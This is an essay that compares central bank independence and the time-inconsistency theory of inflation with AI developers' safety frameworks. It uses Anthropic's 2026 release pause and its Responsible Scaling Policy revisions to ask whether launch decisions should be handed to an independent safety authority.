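# Central Bank Independence as a Model for Delegating AI Safety Decisions

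## Central banks, AI safety frameworks and the case for handing over a decision

Under central bank independence, a government sets the goal of monetary policy, usually low and stable inflation, and leaves interest-rate decisions to officials it cannot instruct or easily dismiss. The usual argument for this is that a government can easily promise low inflation but is then tempted to break the promise. Companies that build advanced AI models make promises that look similar. A company may promise to hold back a model until certain safeguards are ready, but when the launch date arrives, the people who made the promise also decide whether it still applies. The question is whether the promise would be safer if someone else made that decision.

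On 30 November 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, paused the general release of new advanced models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that safety and security measures had to keep up with the pace of development, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The delay is six weeks, according to Johnson (2026) in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, and Amodei may extend it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". Anthropic chose caution in this case, but it judges its own progress and forgoes sales for every week of delay.

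### What makes a central bank independent

A central bank is the public institution that issues a country's money and influences the cost of borrowing across its economy. The Federal Reserve does this in the United States, the European Central Bank (ECB) in the euro area and the Bank of England in the United Kingdom. A central bank's main tool is the interest rate at which it deals with commercial banks, which pass changes on through the rates they charge for mortgages and business loans. A higher rate discourages borrowing and spending, so prices rise more slowly. A lower rate has the opposite effect. Spending and hiring tend to pick up before prices do, which gives a government facing an election a reason to want a cut.

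Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if it is the best one today but will no longer be the best choice when it is time to carry it out, even if nothing unforeseen happens. The remedy is a commitment device, a step people take now to protect themselves from a temptation they expect later. Kovner (2026), in *Resisting the Siren Song of Easy Money*, compares this to Odysseus having his crew tie him to the mast before the ship reached the sirens.

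Central bank independence starts with a mandate, a written statement of the goals that the bank must pursue. The mandate is written by the principal, the party that hands over the decision. The principal is a legislature or a government for a central bank, and would be the board or the owners for a committee inside a company. The rest of the arrangement keeps the principal from steering individual decisions afterwards.

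The ECB is a thorough example. As the ECB (2017) explains in *Why is the ECB independent?*, its decision-makers may not take instructions from any government, and members of its Executive Board serve a non-renewable eight-year term. Nobody can therefore offer them reappointment in return for a convenient vote. National central bank governors, who also sit on the Governing Council, have a minimum term of five years. According to the ECB's *Independence*, both groups can lose office only for incapacity or serious misconduct, and the Court of Justice of the European Union settles any dispute. The ECB also has its own budget, so a government cannot cut its funding after an unwelcome decision. It may not lend to governments or other public bodies. Without that ban, a government short of money could make the bank create it, whatever the bank had decided about interest rates.

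British law is looser in places. Appointed members of the Monetary Policy Committee, which sets interest rates, serve three-year terms under the *Bank of England Act 1998*. The Act's schedule on the *Monetary Policy Committee* (1998), in its original text, allows the Bank to remove an appointed member, with the consent of the Chancellor (the finance minister), for long unexcused absence, bankruptcy, or being "unable or unfit" to do the job. Disagreeing with the Chancellor about interest rates is not a listed ground, though "unfit" is open to some interpretation.

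The British ban on lending to the government also has exceptions, which Salib and Ghazaleh (2025) describe in *The Bank of England's statutory monetary policy objectives*. The Bank may buy government bonds from investors who already hold them, even on a very large scale if the purpose is monetary policy. During the Covid-19 pandemic, some institutional investors suspected that the purpose was partly to fund the deficit. The Bank denied this, but the purchases would have looked much the same either way.

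All of these provisions concern de jure independence, which is written in law or charter. It can differ from de facto independence, which is independence in practice. Kovner notes that the Federal Reserve's de facto independence took decades to develop after Congress had settled its legal form, with a 1951 agreement between the Fed and the Treasury as a landmark. In Britain, the Treasury held a general power to direct the Bank of England from 1946 and never used it. But the Bank believed, according to the account that Salib and Ghazaleh cite, that its Governor would have to resign if the Treasury did.

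### Choosing the goal and choosing the means

"Independent" can mean two things, and the difference matters a good deal for AI. Debelle and Fischer (1994) distinguish them in *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be?* A central bank has goal independence if it is free to set the final goals of monetary policy, for instance by deciding that stable output matters more than stable prices. It has instrument independence, now more often called operational independence, if it is free to choose how to reach its goals, even if someone else set them. A bank whose only task was to make the money supply grow at a stated rate would have neither kind.

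The Bank of England has operational independence only. Under the *Bank of England Act 1998* its first objective is price stability and its second, subject to the first, is to support the government's economic policy. At least once a year the Treasury must specify what price stability consists of, in a notice that it publishes and lays before Parliament. HM Treasury's *Monetary policy remit* (2025) is one of these notices. In 1998 the Treasury gave up its power to direct the Bank on monetary policy. The nine members of the Bank's Monetary Policy Committee have one vote each and meet at least eight times a year. If inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point, the Governor must write an open letter to explain why.

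That happened in spring 2026, when the Governor and the Chancellor exchanged letters after inflation reached 3.3% in March against a target of 2%. In the reply published by HM Treasury, the Chancellor left responsibility for returning inflation to target with the committee and affirmed its independence. The Treasury has a reserve power to override the Bank in extreme economic circumstances, but only openly and with Parliament's approval, and has never used it.

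Bailey (2026), in *Central bank independence*, a speech he gave as Governor of the Bank of England, observes that few independent central banks set their own objectives. Debelle and Fischer, who think a central bank can be too independent, give a reason for this limit. They think that holding inflation steadier tends to make recessions longer and deeper, and they do not want officials shielded from politics to make that trade-off.

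Debelle and Fischer were writing about monetary policy, and applying their distinction to AI is an inference. Goal independence for an AI safety body would mean deciding how much risk the public should bear from, for example, a biological attack planned with a model's help. Operational independence would mean deciding whether a particular model and its safeguards stay within a limit that someone else has set. Handing over the second decision is much easier to defend, but the limit has to be clear enough to apply. An inflation target is unusually clear. Bailey contrasts it with financial stability, which central banks are also responsible for but which cannot be measured by a single number. An AI safety mandate would probably resemble the one for financial stability.

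### What AI developers promise, and who applies the promise

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and which safeguards must be in place if it finds them. Companies began publishing these frameworks in September 2023, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to do so. METR, a research organisation that helped originate the idea, counted twelve frameworks in its 2025 comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The capabilities they most often cover are cyberattacks, the automation of AI research and help with biological weapons.

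Most of these frameworks rest on if-then commitments. A 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describes them this way: if a model has capability X, the developer must have mitigations Y in place, delaying deployment or development if necessary. In the primer's worked example, X is the ability to coach a malicious actor well enough to give that person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. Y requires that determined users reliably fail to get such coaching from the model, and that terrorists be highly unlikely to obtain its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, since a thief could use them to remove its safeguards. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should not deploy or even store such a model.

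A commitment like this is tested at the launch decision, when a developer decides whether to release a model or use it widely inside the company. The definition includes internal use because some dangers can arise before a public release. OpenAI's framework, for example, requires safeguards during development for models in its highest capability tier, regardless of deployment plans. The developer's own leadership usually makes the launch decision, often with advice from an internal safety group. Legislation has so far had limited effect on this arrangement. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, but the developer still writes the text and is the first to interpret it.

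It also takes a lot of interpreting. The ideal test of the "if" in the Carnegie example would give novices the model and some basic equipment and count how many produced a weapon, but nobody can responsibly run it. Developers therefore rely mostly on easier tests, such as questions about biology and chemistry. A low score may mean that the model lacks the capability or that the testers did not prompt it well enough. A high score may reflect real skill or memorisation of similar questions. The "then" also requires judgement. OpenAI commits not to deploy a highly capable model until its risks are "sufficiently minimized", and somebody has to decide what counts as sufficient.

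### Two ways to protect a promise

A developer can weaken a safety commitment by changing its text, reading it leniently or granting an exception. One protection is to entrench the text by making it hard to amend. For example, a company could require a board supermajority or a long period of public notice for any change. Another is to delegate the decision. The text stays as easy to change as before, but someone who is not tempted to weaken the commitment applies it. For AI, that would be a safety authority, a body inside or outside the developer with the power to block, delay or set conditions on a launch.

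All twelve frameworks in METR's comparison provide for their own revision, while only nine contain conditions for halting deployment. Entrenching the text would stop companies from loosening their commitments by rewriting them, but not by interpreting them loosely. Even if the words "sufficiently minimized" could never change, a company in a hurry could still decide that its current safeguards were sufficient.

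Economists faced the same choice in monetary policy, and many of them initially favoured a written rule. Debelle and Fischer point out that the theory of time inconsistency was originally an argument for a monetary rule, such as a fixed growth rate for the money supply, and against discretion, which means deciding afresh each time without being bound by an earlier promise. A technical institute could carry out such a rule without an independent central bank, and anyone with the statistics could see a breach. A more elaborate rule could prescribe a response to each kind of economic shock. The case for an independent decision-maker arises only when nobody can specify all the shocks in advance, because someone must then use judgement and it matters who that person is.

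British experience since 1997 bears this out. The first remit letter to the Bank of England expressly mentioned only conventional tools, namely interest rates and dealings in foreign currency. After the financial crisis, the Bank began buying government bonds with newly created money (quantitative easing). Its existing objectives allowed this because the Act neither lists permitted instruments nor defines monetary policy. When the opposition asked for a definition, the minister in charge of the bill replied that she did not think a precise one was possible, and the government wanted a law that could cope with change. If Parliament had fixed a list in the Act, it would have had to amend the law during a crisis, when the pressure for easy money was greatest.

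AI developers are in a worse position to write complete rules than Parliament was. Anthropic replaced its framework in February 2026, and *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap* reports the company's admission that its capability thresholds had turned out "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Entrenching the earlier text would have locked in the ambiguity. But a company might rewrite an ambiguous threshold because it has learned something or because it wants to launch, and an outsider can't tell which from the new wording alone. This is the strongest reason to want someone without a stake in the launch to apply the commitment.

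Delegation has its own drawbacks. The authority can be wrong, it may know less about the model than the people who built it, and if it gains nothing from a useful launch it may block too many. Delegation also still requires some entrenchment, because a principal who can dismiss the decision-maker on launch day has not really handed over the decision. Somebody therefore has to entrench a second, much shorter text specifying who decides, for how long, and on what grounds they can lose the job. The British Treasury can redefine price stability in a public annual letter, but it cannot use that letter to remove a committee member because of how they voted.

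Even a short legal text can fail to protect an agency's independence. In June 2026 the US Supreme Court overturned a 91-year-old precedent and ruled that presidents may dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will, although federal statutes required a cause. Sherman (2026) reports in *Supreme Court says Fed's Cook can keep her job for now* that the justices exempted only the Federal Reserve. They voted five to four to let Lisa Cook, a Fed governor whom President Trump had tried to dismiss over allegations of mortgage fraud, stay in office while she contests the dismissal. Cook denies the allegations and says the dispute is about her refusal to bow to political pressure over interest rates. Chief Justice John Roberts added in a footnote that nothing forbids the president from trying again, as long as Cook gets proper notice and a chance to answer.

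## Why a promise of low inflation is not believed

Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), one of two joint papers that won them the 2004 Nobel Prize in economics, introduced the idea that a government's promise of low inflation is weak even when the government means it. They were arguing against optimal control theory, a branch of mathematics for steering a system towards a goal, which many economists wanted to use to manage the economy. The method is to pick the best action given the system's current state, then repeat. It suits systems that don't look ahead. People are harder to steer because they try to predict what the government will do and act on the prediction before the government has done anything.

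Kydland and Prescott's simplest example is about building on a flood plain. Suppose it would be best for the country if nobody built houses there, and the government announces that it will never pay for dams and levees. If people believed this, they would build elsewhere and the government would never have to pay. But once houses stand on the plain, protecting them is worth the cost, and everyone can work that out in advance. So people build the houses, and the government then builds the levees. The government has made the best available choice at every date and still ends up with a result it wanted to avoid. A law against building on the plain would have prevented this.

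Patents raise the same problem. Before an invention exists, a government wants to promise the inventor a temporary monopoly to encourage people to invent. Once the invention exists, the monopoly only restricts its use, so cancelling the patent would be efficient, but hardly anyone recommends this. Economists ask how long patents should last, weighing the incentive to invent against the harm from restricting use, and expect the government to stick to the answer. Choosing the best inflation rate afresh each year was standard advice, but Kydland and Prescott thought it as absurd as deciding afresh whether to honour each patent.

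The general argument needs only two periods. The public makes a decision in the first, such as whether to build, and the government acts in the second. To plan well, the government must consider how people's expectations of its action will affect their decision. But by the second period that decision has already been made, so a government that chooses again ignores this effect. Kydland and Prescott call the resulting policy "consistent". It is worse than the best plan unless the expected action doesn't influence what people do beforehand, or that influence doesn't affect anyone's welfare.

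Kydland and Prescott also simulated a government that uses an investment tax credit to steady the economy. The government picks the best credit given how firms have behaved so far, firms adapt to the new policy, economists re-estimate firms' behaviour, and the government picks again. In one run, the first two rounds helped, but later rounds left the economy decidedly worse off than if the government had left the credit alone. In another, the process never settled and the fluctuations kept growing. Whenever the process did settle, Kydland and Prescott could find a fixed rule that did better, usually by a wide margin. The simulations were stylised, and they did not regard them as a tested theory of economic fluctuations.

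### The inflation game in numbers

Kydland and Prescott treated inflation in a few pages and a diagram. In *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural Rate Model*, Barro and Gordon (1983) expanded the example into a full model by adding an account of how people form expectations. Their model uses unemployment, but the same logic is a little simpler in terms of output.

The game starts when firms and workers agree on wages for the coming year. Workers care about what their wages will buy, so both sides build in the inflation rate they expect, πe. The policymaker then chooses actual inflation, π. (Barro and Gordon have both sides choose at the same moment. The result is the same, because the policymaker still has to take expectations as given.) If prices rise faster than the wage-setters expected, labour becomes cheap relative to the prices that firms charge. Firms hire more people,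 and output rises above its natural level, which is where it settles when nobody is surprised. In the simplest version,

y = π − πe

where y is the percentage by which output exceeds its natural level. The policymaker wants to make the following loss as small as possible:

loss = π² + λ(y − k)²

The first term is the loss from inflation. The second is the loss from missing an output target k percent above the natural level, and λ is the weight the policymaker gives to this second loss.

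In Barro and Gordon's model, the policymaker wants more output than the natural level because taxes and unemployment benefits discourage work. Someone deciding whether to work an extra hour counts only the pay left after tax, while society gains everything the hour produces. People therefore work less than would be best for society as a whole. The policymaker shares the public's preferences, and k measures a real shortfall.

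Once the wage-setters have fixed πe, the policymaker can only choose π. Substituting the first equation into the second gives a loss of π² + λ(π − πe − k)², which is smallest when

π = λ(πe + k) / (1 + λ)

The wage-setters can do this calculation too. They know that the policymaker will respond to whatever they expect, so they look for a rate that the policymaker would actually deliver if they expected it. Setting πe equal to π gives

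π = λk

Suppose λ is 0.5 and k is 4, so the policymaker would like output to be 4% above its natural level. Inflation under discretion is then 2%. People expect this, so output stays at its natural level, and the loss is 2² + 0.5 × 4² = 12. If the policymaker promised zero inflation, people believed the promise and the policymaker kept it, output would also be at its natural level, but the loss would be only 0.5 × 4² = 8.

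A policymaker whose promise people believe can do even better by breaking it. If people expect zero inflation (πe = 0), the policymaker's best choice of inflation is 0.5 × 4 / 1.5, or about 1.33%. Output then rises 1.33% above its natural level, and the loss falls to 5.33.

| What happens | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Output relative to natural level | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People believe the promise and the policymaker keeps it | 0% | 0% | 0% | 8 |
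| People believe the promise and the policymaker breaks it | 0% | 1.33% | +1.33% | 5.33 |
| Discretion: people expect 2% and get it | 2% | 2% | 0% | 12 |
| People expect 2% and the policymaker delivers zero anyway | 2% | 0% | −2% | 18 |

The last row shows why a policymaker can't solve the problem just by delivering zero inflation for a year. If wages have already been set in the expectation of 2% inflation, zero inflation makes labour expensive and causes a recession, and the loss rises from 12 to 18. So zero inflation isn't the policymaker's best choice whether people expect zero or 2%.

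The loss of 5.33 cannot last because it requires people to expect zero inflation while they experience 1.33%. If they learn slowly and expect 1.33% the next year, the policymaker's best choice is 1.78%. If they then expect 1.78%, it is 1.93%, and inflation keeps rising towards 2%. It stops there because the harm from slightly more inflation equals the benefit of the extra output. Barro and Gordon's wage-setters don't need years to learn this, because they solve the policymaker's problem in advance and expect 2% from the start. The beneficial surprise therefore never happens. Because everyone knows the policymaker could still create a surprise at any time, no promise of zero inflation is believable.

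The inflation bias in this example is 2 percentage points, and it does not raise output. The bias grows with both λ and k. If k rose from 4 to 6, inflation under discretion would rise to 3% and output would not change. Barro and Gordon used relationships like these to predict that inflation would rise when a country gives up a restraint such as the gold standard, and when taxes or a higher natural rate of unemployment increase the benefit of surprise inflation. They also found that the less society minds inflation relative to unemployment, the more inflation it gets, without any fall in unemployment. They say that telling such a policymaker to aim for stable prices is like telling a firm to produce more from the same inputs.

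### What the result depends on

Four of the model's assumptions produce the bias, and removing any one of them changes the outcome.

- Other people must commit themselves before they know what the policymaker will do. If every wage adjusted automatically to actual inflation, a surprise would not make labour any cheaper. Barro and Gordon discuss the equivalent for government debt, where inflation cannot erode bonds whose payments rise with prices.
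- A surprise must pay. In the example it pays because λ and k are both above zero. It can also pay in other ways: unexpected inflation raises revenue for a government that issues money, and it reduces the real value of what the government owes. Barro and Gordon point out that these gains would produce the bias even without any effect on employment.
- People must see the temptation coming. If wage-setters went on expecting zero whatever happened, the policymaker could have the loss of 5.33 every year. Their foresight need not be perfect, though. Kydland and Prescott require only that people have some idea of how policymakers respond to economic conditions.
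- Nothing can hold the policymaker to the promise. If a law made it impossible to deliver more than zero inflation, wage-setters would expect zero and the loss would be 8. This comparison leaves out the cost of enforcing the law, as Barro and Gordon acknowledge.

The problem can arise even when policymakers have good motives. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, stresses how surprising this was. People had long complained about greedy rulers and conflicts between social groups, but Kydland and Prescott's problem arises even in a society of identical households. A more honest policymaker with the same preferences and the same freedom would face the same choice. The lecture *Credibility and monetary policy* (Bank of England, 1995) therefore distinguishes credibility from trust, and calls an announced policy credible if it will be in the authorities' interest to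 carry it out when the time comes.

Governments also break promises for more familiar reasons, such as impatience, and from outside these cases can look the same. A government facing an election, for example, may want the jobs now and the higher prices later. In the example above, the extra output and the extra inflation arrive together, so impatience cannot explain the choice. Kydland and Prescott also stress that their result does not come from shortsightedness. Their policymakers consider the whole future, but have no reason to care how expectations of their policy affected decisions people have already made.

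A new government may drop its predecessor's inflation target because voters have elected a government that cares more about jobs. That is a change in preferences. In the model, by contrast, λ and k stay the same, and the policymaker breaks the promise even though its preferences haven't changed since it made the promise. Kydland and Prescott distinguish their problem from an older one, in which each generation has different preferences from the last.

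New information can also justify dropping a plan. A jump in oil prices, for example, may make last year's inflation target a poor guide to this year's policy. But even if a plan states how policy will respond to an oil shock, the policymaker may still be tempted to depart from that response when the shock arrives. In the numerical example, nothing unforeseen happens. The distinction matters because binding a policymaker helps against time inconsistency but does harm if the policymaker has learned something that the promise did not allow for.

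### Do central bankers want the surprise?

If k is zero, the formula gives zero inflation for any value of λ, even when the central bank has complete discretion and makes no promise. Alan Blinder, a Princeton economist who was vice chairman of the Federal Reserve from 1994 to 1996, based an objection on this in lectures published in 1998. He argued that central bankers do not aim for output above its natural level, so they have no reason to create surprise inflation and nobody needs to constrain them.

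The Fed's own reading of its mandate supports this. According to Blinder (2019), in *What does Jerome Powell know that William McChesney Martin didn't*, the Fed takes "maximum employment" to mean bringing unemployment down to its natural rate, so it does not aim to push unemployment any lower. Blinder also points out that the United States and Britain brought inflation down sharply and painfully soon after Kydland and Prescott published their paper. Neither Paul Volcker, who became chairman of the Fed in 1979, nor Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, gave in to the temptation described in the model. Blinder attributes their success to tough decisions made with full discretion, and argues that rules and the commitment devices in the academic literature had little to do with it.

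In the model, Volcker and Thatcher chose the bottom row of the table. With λ at 0.5 and k at 4, a policymaker who looked only at the current year would not do that, but one who looked further ahead might. If a single year of recession were enough to convince wage-setters, the policymaker would recover the extra loss of 6 in a year and a half, at 4 a year. In a second paper, Barro and Gordon found that fear of losing a reputation can partly replace a binding rule. But once people expected zero inflation again, the gain from surprising them would return. The disinflations prove that determined people can bring inflation down under discretion, but are weaker evidence that it will stay down under their successors.

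Volcker's case is also less clear than Blinder's summary suggests. From 1979 to 1982 the Fed said it was controlling the growth of the money supply, whatever happened to interest rates. Blinder calls this an unusual commitment device and quotes Volcker's memoir, in which Volcker valued the approach partly because it disciplined the Fed, and compared it to being lashed to the mast. The Fed abandoned it in the summer of 1982, when inflation was already falling, so the commitment was not very binding. But Volcker evidently thought discretion alone was not enough.

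The usual reply to Blinder is that politicians are the ones who are tempted. González-Páramo (2024), in *In Defense of Central Bank Independence against its Enthusiasts*, lists what a government might want from monetary policy besides stable prices: a stimulus before an election, cheap finance for its deficit, or easy credit for a favoured industry. Voters and investors know this, so they discount even the government's sincere promises. On this account, a central banker may well have a k of zero but answers to a politician whose k is 4. If pressure from the politician made the bank act as if k were 1, a quarter of the way from zero to 4, inflation in the example would be 0.5%.

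Thatcher's case is a difficulty for this reply because the Bank of England was not independent at the time. She controlled monetary policy and should, on this account, have been tempted to inflate, yet she chose the recession. Similarly, Jimmy Carter appointed Volcker to fight inflation although he knew that it could hurt him politically. Politicians therefore don't always want surprise inflation, but the reply requires only that they sometimes do, and that wage-setters cannot tell in advance which kind of government they will have.

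Recent evidence on political pressure is mixed. *Central bank independence – why it matters* (Nagel, 2026), a speech by the president of Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, describes a study by two of the bank's economists, Ivan Frankovic and Sören Karau. They measured how financial markets moved around President Trump's social media posts and selected press reports about pressure on the Fed. When pressure rose, the dollar and share prices fell. Yields on US government bonds also fell, which suggests that investors expected lower interest rates. But expected inflation did not rise, and if anything declined slightly, whereas the model predicts an increase if investors think the Fed is giving way. Nagel thinks investors worried about the integrity of American institutions and about growth. They may also have expected the Fed to resist.

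Blinder is probably right about most central bankers, at least in countries where they are free to follow their own judgement. That weakens the case for imposing a mechanical rule on a bank that is already independent. It weakens the case for independence much less, because it matters who makes the decision if governments are sometimes tempted and officials are not.

### Independence was not the original remedy

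Nagel notes that economists commonly cite both founding papers in support of central bank independence, although neither paper argued for it. Kydland and Prescott wanted simple rules, with procedures that made them slow to change except in an emergency. They suggested that Congress could legislate rules for monetary and fiscal policy that would take effect only after two years. The delay addresses the source of the problem, because a policymaker cannot surprise anyone with a change announced two years ahead. Barro and Gordon also compared discretion with a binding rule, and considered whether reputation could substitute for the rule.

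Some central banks were independent before this theory existed, for other reasons. Nagel dates the Bundesbank's independence to August 1957, twenty years before Kydland and Prescott's paper. González-Páramo counts only five central banks with much independence before 1980: those of West Germany, Switzerland, Austria and Denmark, and the Federal Reserve. The model later gave economists a reason to recommend independence more widely.

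But in the model, independence helps only if it gives the decision to someone whose preferences or incentives differ from the government's. An official who cannot be dismissed but has the same λ and k as the government would make the same calculation and deliver the same 2% inflation. Nagel credits Kenneth Rogoff with the first concrete proposal for choosing someone different. Rogoff suggested in 1985 that governments delegate monetary policy to a central banker who is particularly averse to inflation.

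## Whether an AI developer's launch decision has the same structure

Rogoff's proposal solves a problem that AI developers may not have. In the inflation model, a promise of low inflation fails because wage-setters must act first, the policymaker gains from surprise inflation, people can anticipate that temptation, and nothing binds the policymaker to the promise. A launch decision meets some of these conditions better than others. Kydland and Prescott wrote about economic policy, so applying their argument to AI launches is an inference.

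### Who relies on the promise before the launch

Employees are the closest counterpart to the wage-setters. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates and that many joined because of some responsible practice it was known for. He asks recruits to give this reason to the companies they turned down, and says those companies then take much more interest in the practice. If the practice is a promise to hold back dangerous models, the recruits turned down other jobs because of it, and may work for years before the company has to keep it.

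A developer's rivals can also rely on its safety promise. Anthropic (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023. A company that pays for safeguards because its competitor has promised to do the same is worse off if the competitor stops.

Lawmakers may avoid strict rules if companies seem to be restraining themselves, but it's hard to show that this happened. California, New York and the European Union have since made safety frameworks a legal requirement, so the voluntary frameworks also encouraged legislation. There is better evidence that voluntary frameworks held back campaigners. *RSPs are pauses done right*, an essay by an Anthropic employee, criticized advocates of an AI pause for lacking a coherent policy position and recommended good Responsible Scaling Policies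 as a necessary first step. A reader who accepted this would have spent less effort campaigning for an immediate pause.

Investors and customers are the least committed, because a shareholder can sell the next morning and a customer can usually switch. They do seem to notice safety decisions. Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7% after it announced its six-week delay, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). But rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption, and some of the rise may have been relief that the delay had a more ordinary cause.

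All of these people are freer than a worker whose wage is fixed for a year. Employees can resign, and Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers have broken with Anthropic in recent months. But employees can't take back work they have already done, and a legislature can't go back to a session when it could have acted. So the argument still applies, though less strongly than it does to wages.

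### What the developer gains by loosening

Loosening lets the developer launch earlier. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. An earlier launch brings in revenue whether or not anyone expected the company to hold the model back. Inflation, by contrast, raises output only if people did not expect it. Kydland and Prescott's patent example is a closer match, because a government gains by cancelling an existing patent whether or not the inventor expected it.

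As an example with invented numbers, suppose that supporters' trust is worth 10 to a developer because it brings better recruits and makes lawmakers more receptive. The developer receives this trust before the launch and, for simplicity, keeps it whatever happens afterwards. Holding the model back costs the developer 6 in lost sales and market position but spares it 2 of harm, such as lawsuits after an accident. The developer doesn't count harm to everyone else.

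| What happens | Value of trust | Cost of holding back | Harm avoided | Developer's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters trust the promise and the developer keeps it | 10 | −6 | 2 | 6 |
| Supporters trust the promise and the developer loosens it | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Supporters give no trust and the developer launches | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Supporters give no trust and the developer holds back anyway | 0 | −6 | 2 | −4 |

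At launch, the developer saves 4 by loosening, whether or not supporters trusted it. Supporters can foresee this, so they don't trust the developer, and it ends with 0. It would have ended with 6 if it could have made them believe its promise. This is time inconsistency, because the developer has learned nothing new and its preferences have not changed.

The developer can solve this problem by giving the launch decision to a safety authority that loses nothing when a model is late. Supporters then expect the authority to hold the model back, so they give their trust, and the developer gets a payoff of 6. Before the launch, the developer should therefore want such an authority.

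But this depends on supporters expecting the developer to be tempted to loosen its promise. If they believe the promise regardless, the developer can loosen it and get 10, and has no selfish reason to hand over the decision. The supporters then bear the loss, so the demand for an authority would have to come from them.

The last condition is that nothing forces the developer to keep its commitments, and voluntary frameworks come close to meeting this condition. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes and the board approves them. Anthropic need not publish a new version until the day it takes effect, whereas Kydland and Prescott suggested a two-year wait before new rules took effect. Anthropic revised its policy four times between February and July 2026, though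 it describes many of the changes as clarifications.

### When a rival raises the cost

Now suppose that a rival is about to launch a similar model, and that the developer would lose 15 by holding back because its customers would leave. If supporters trust the promise and the developer keeps it, the result is 10 − 15 + 2 = −3. Making no promise gives 0, so the developer would now refuse to bind itself even in advance. Its preference for launching is the same before and after supporters decide, so its plan is no longer time-inconsistent.

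With these numbers, the developer is tempted to loosen whenever it loses more than 2 by holding back, and would want to bind itself in advance as long as it loses less than 12. Between 2 and 12, the problem is time inconsistency, and a safety authority helps. Above 12, the problem is the race, and the board would have no reason to create an authority that leaves the company with −3 and would want to abolish one that already existed.

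The public might still want the developer to hold back. If the launch would cause other people a harm of 20, they would gain much more from a delay than the developer would lose. But the developer won't delay voluntarily, so someone outside has to apply pressure, preferably a regulator that binds the rival too.

The outcome also depends on what the rival wants. Suppose the cost falls back to 6 if both companies hold back. Each then gets 6 if both make the promise and keep it, so a promise to hold back if the other does could be enough, provided each can check what the other is doing. But suppose overtaking a rival that is holding back is worth 9. If the rival holds back, the developer gets 9 by racing and 6 by holding back. If the rival races, the developer gets 0 by racing and −3 by holding back. Each company therefore does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 0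 instead of 6.

Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to AI developers in July. It quotes Leo Gao of OpenAI as saying "we must coordinate to slow down the race". Companies can escape the dilemma through an enforced agreement, whereas a separate safety authority in each company would leave the incentives unchanged. Coordination would also bring back the original problem, because once its rival was holding back, each company would again lose little enough from the promise to find it worth making, and would again be tempted to break it at its own launch.

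### How Anthropic dropped its implied pause

Anthropic's experience is the best available test of these ideas, because the company made a strong promise, kept it for more than two years, and then withdrew it and explained why. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that would keep the risk acceptable. It grouped these safeguards into AI Safety Levels and required Anthropic to pause if a model crossed a capability threshold before the next level of safeguards was ready.

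It never had to. Anthropic put the third level into effect in May 2025, mainly to prevent people from using its models to make chemical and biological weapons, and says it could do this at reasonable cost. It had left the fourth level and above largely undefined.

Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, removed the language that implied a pause. Williams and Freund of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard. It divided its future safeguards into those it will adopt whatever its rivals do and those it only recommends for the whole industry. It moved protection against model theft by state-backed attackers to the second group. A new roadmap sets public safety goals, but Anthropic says they are not hard commitments.

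Anthropic justifies its policy change mainly as a response to a collective action problem, which no company can solve alone. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for. In the example's terms, Anthropic changed its policy because it expected the loss from holding back to rise from 6 to 15.

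The February announcement gives other reasons too. One is that the capability thresholds proved ambiguous. Anthropic's models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't argue convincingly that the risk is low, but those tests don't show that it is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but evidence this weak was unlikely to persuade anyone. The announcement also cites a political climate hostile to regulation and a security standard for defending against the most capable state attackers. The research institute RAND, which developed the standard, calls it "currently not possible".

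Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0, has said that under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to pause or slow down alone if it declared that a model had crossed one of the next thresholds. He expected this to damage the company badly and do the public little good, so he felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant capabilities, or that safeguards were on track to be strong enough. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable judgements, but he wanted to remove the pressure, and had been arguing for the change for about a year.

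He also rejects the prisoner's dilemma as a description of the industry. In his view, some companies close behind the leaders would treat a leader's pause as a chance to catch up, and would prefer the race to a joint slowdown. If he is right, a voluntary agreement would not restrain them.

Williams and Freund reacted negatively to version 3.0 at first but became more positive as they studied it. They think openly dropping the promise was the best of Anthropic's three options. Keeping it and pausing when necessary would have meant falling behind. Keeping it but using an existing exception for cases where rivals lacked similar safeguards would have given Anthropic a reason to understate how much risk it was adding. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause.

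Williams and Freund still worry that a published report admitting to high risk would attract much less attention than a real pause, which would have been a credible signal that the danger was serious. They also worry that other companies might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. If the problem really is one of collective action, they argue, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation.

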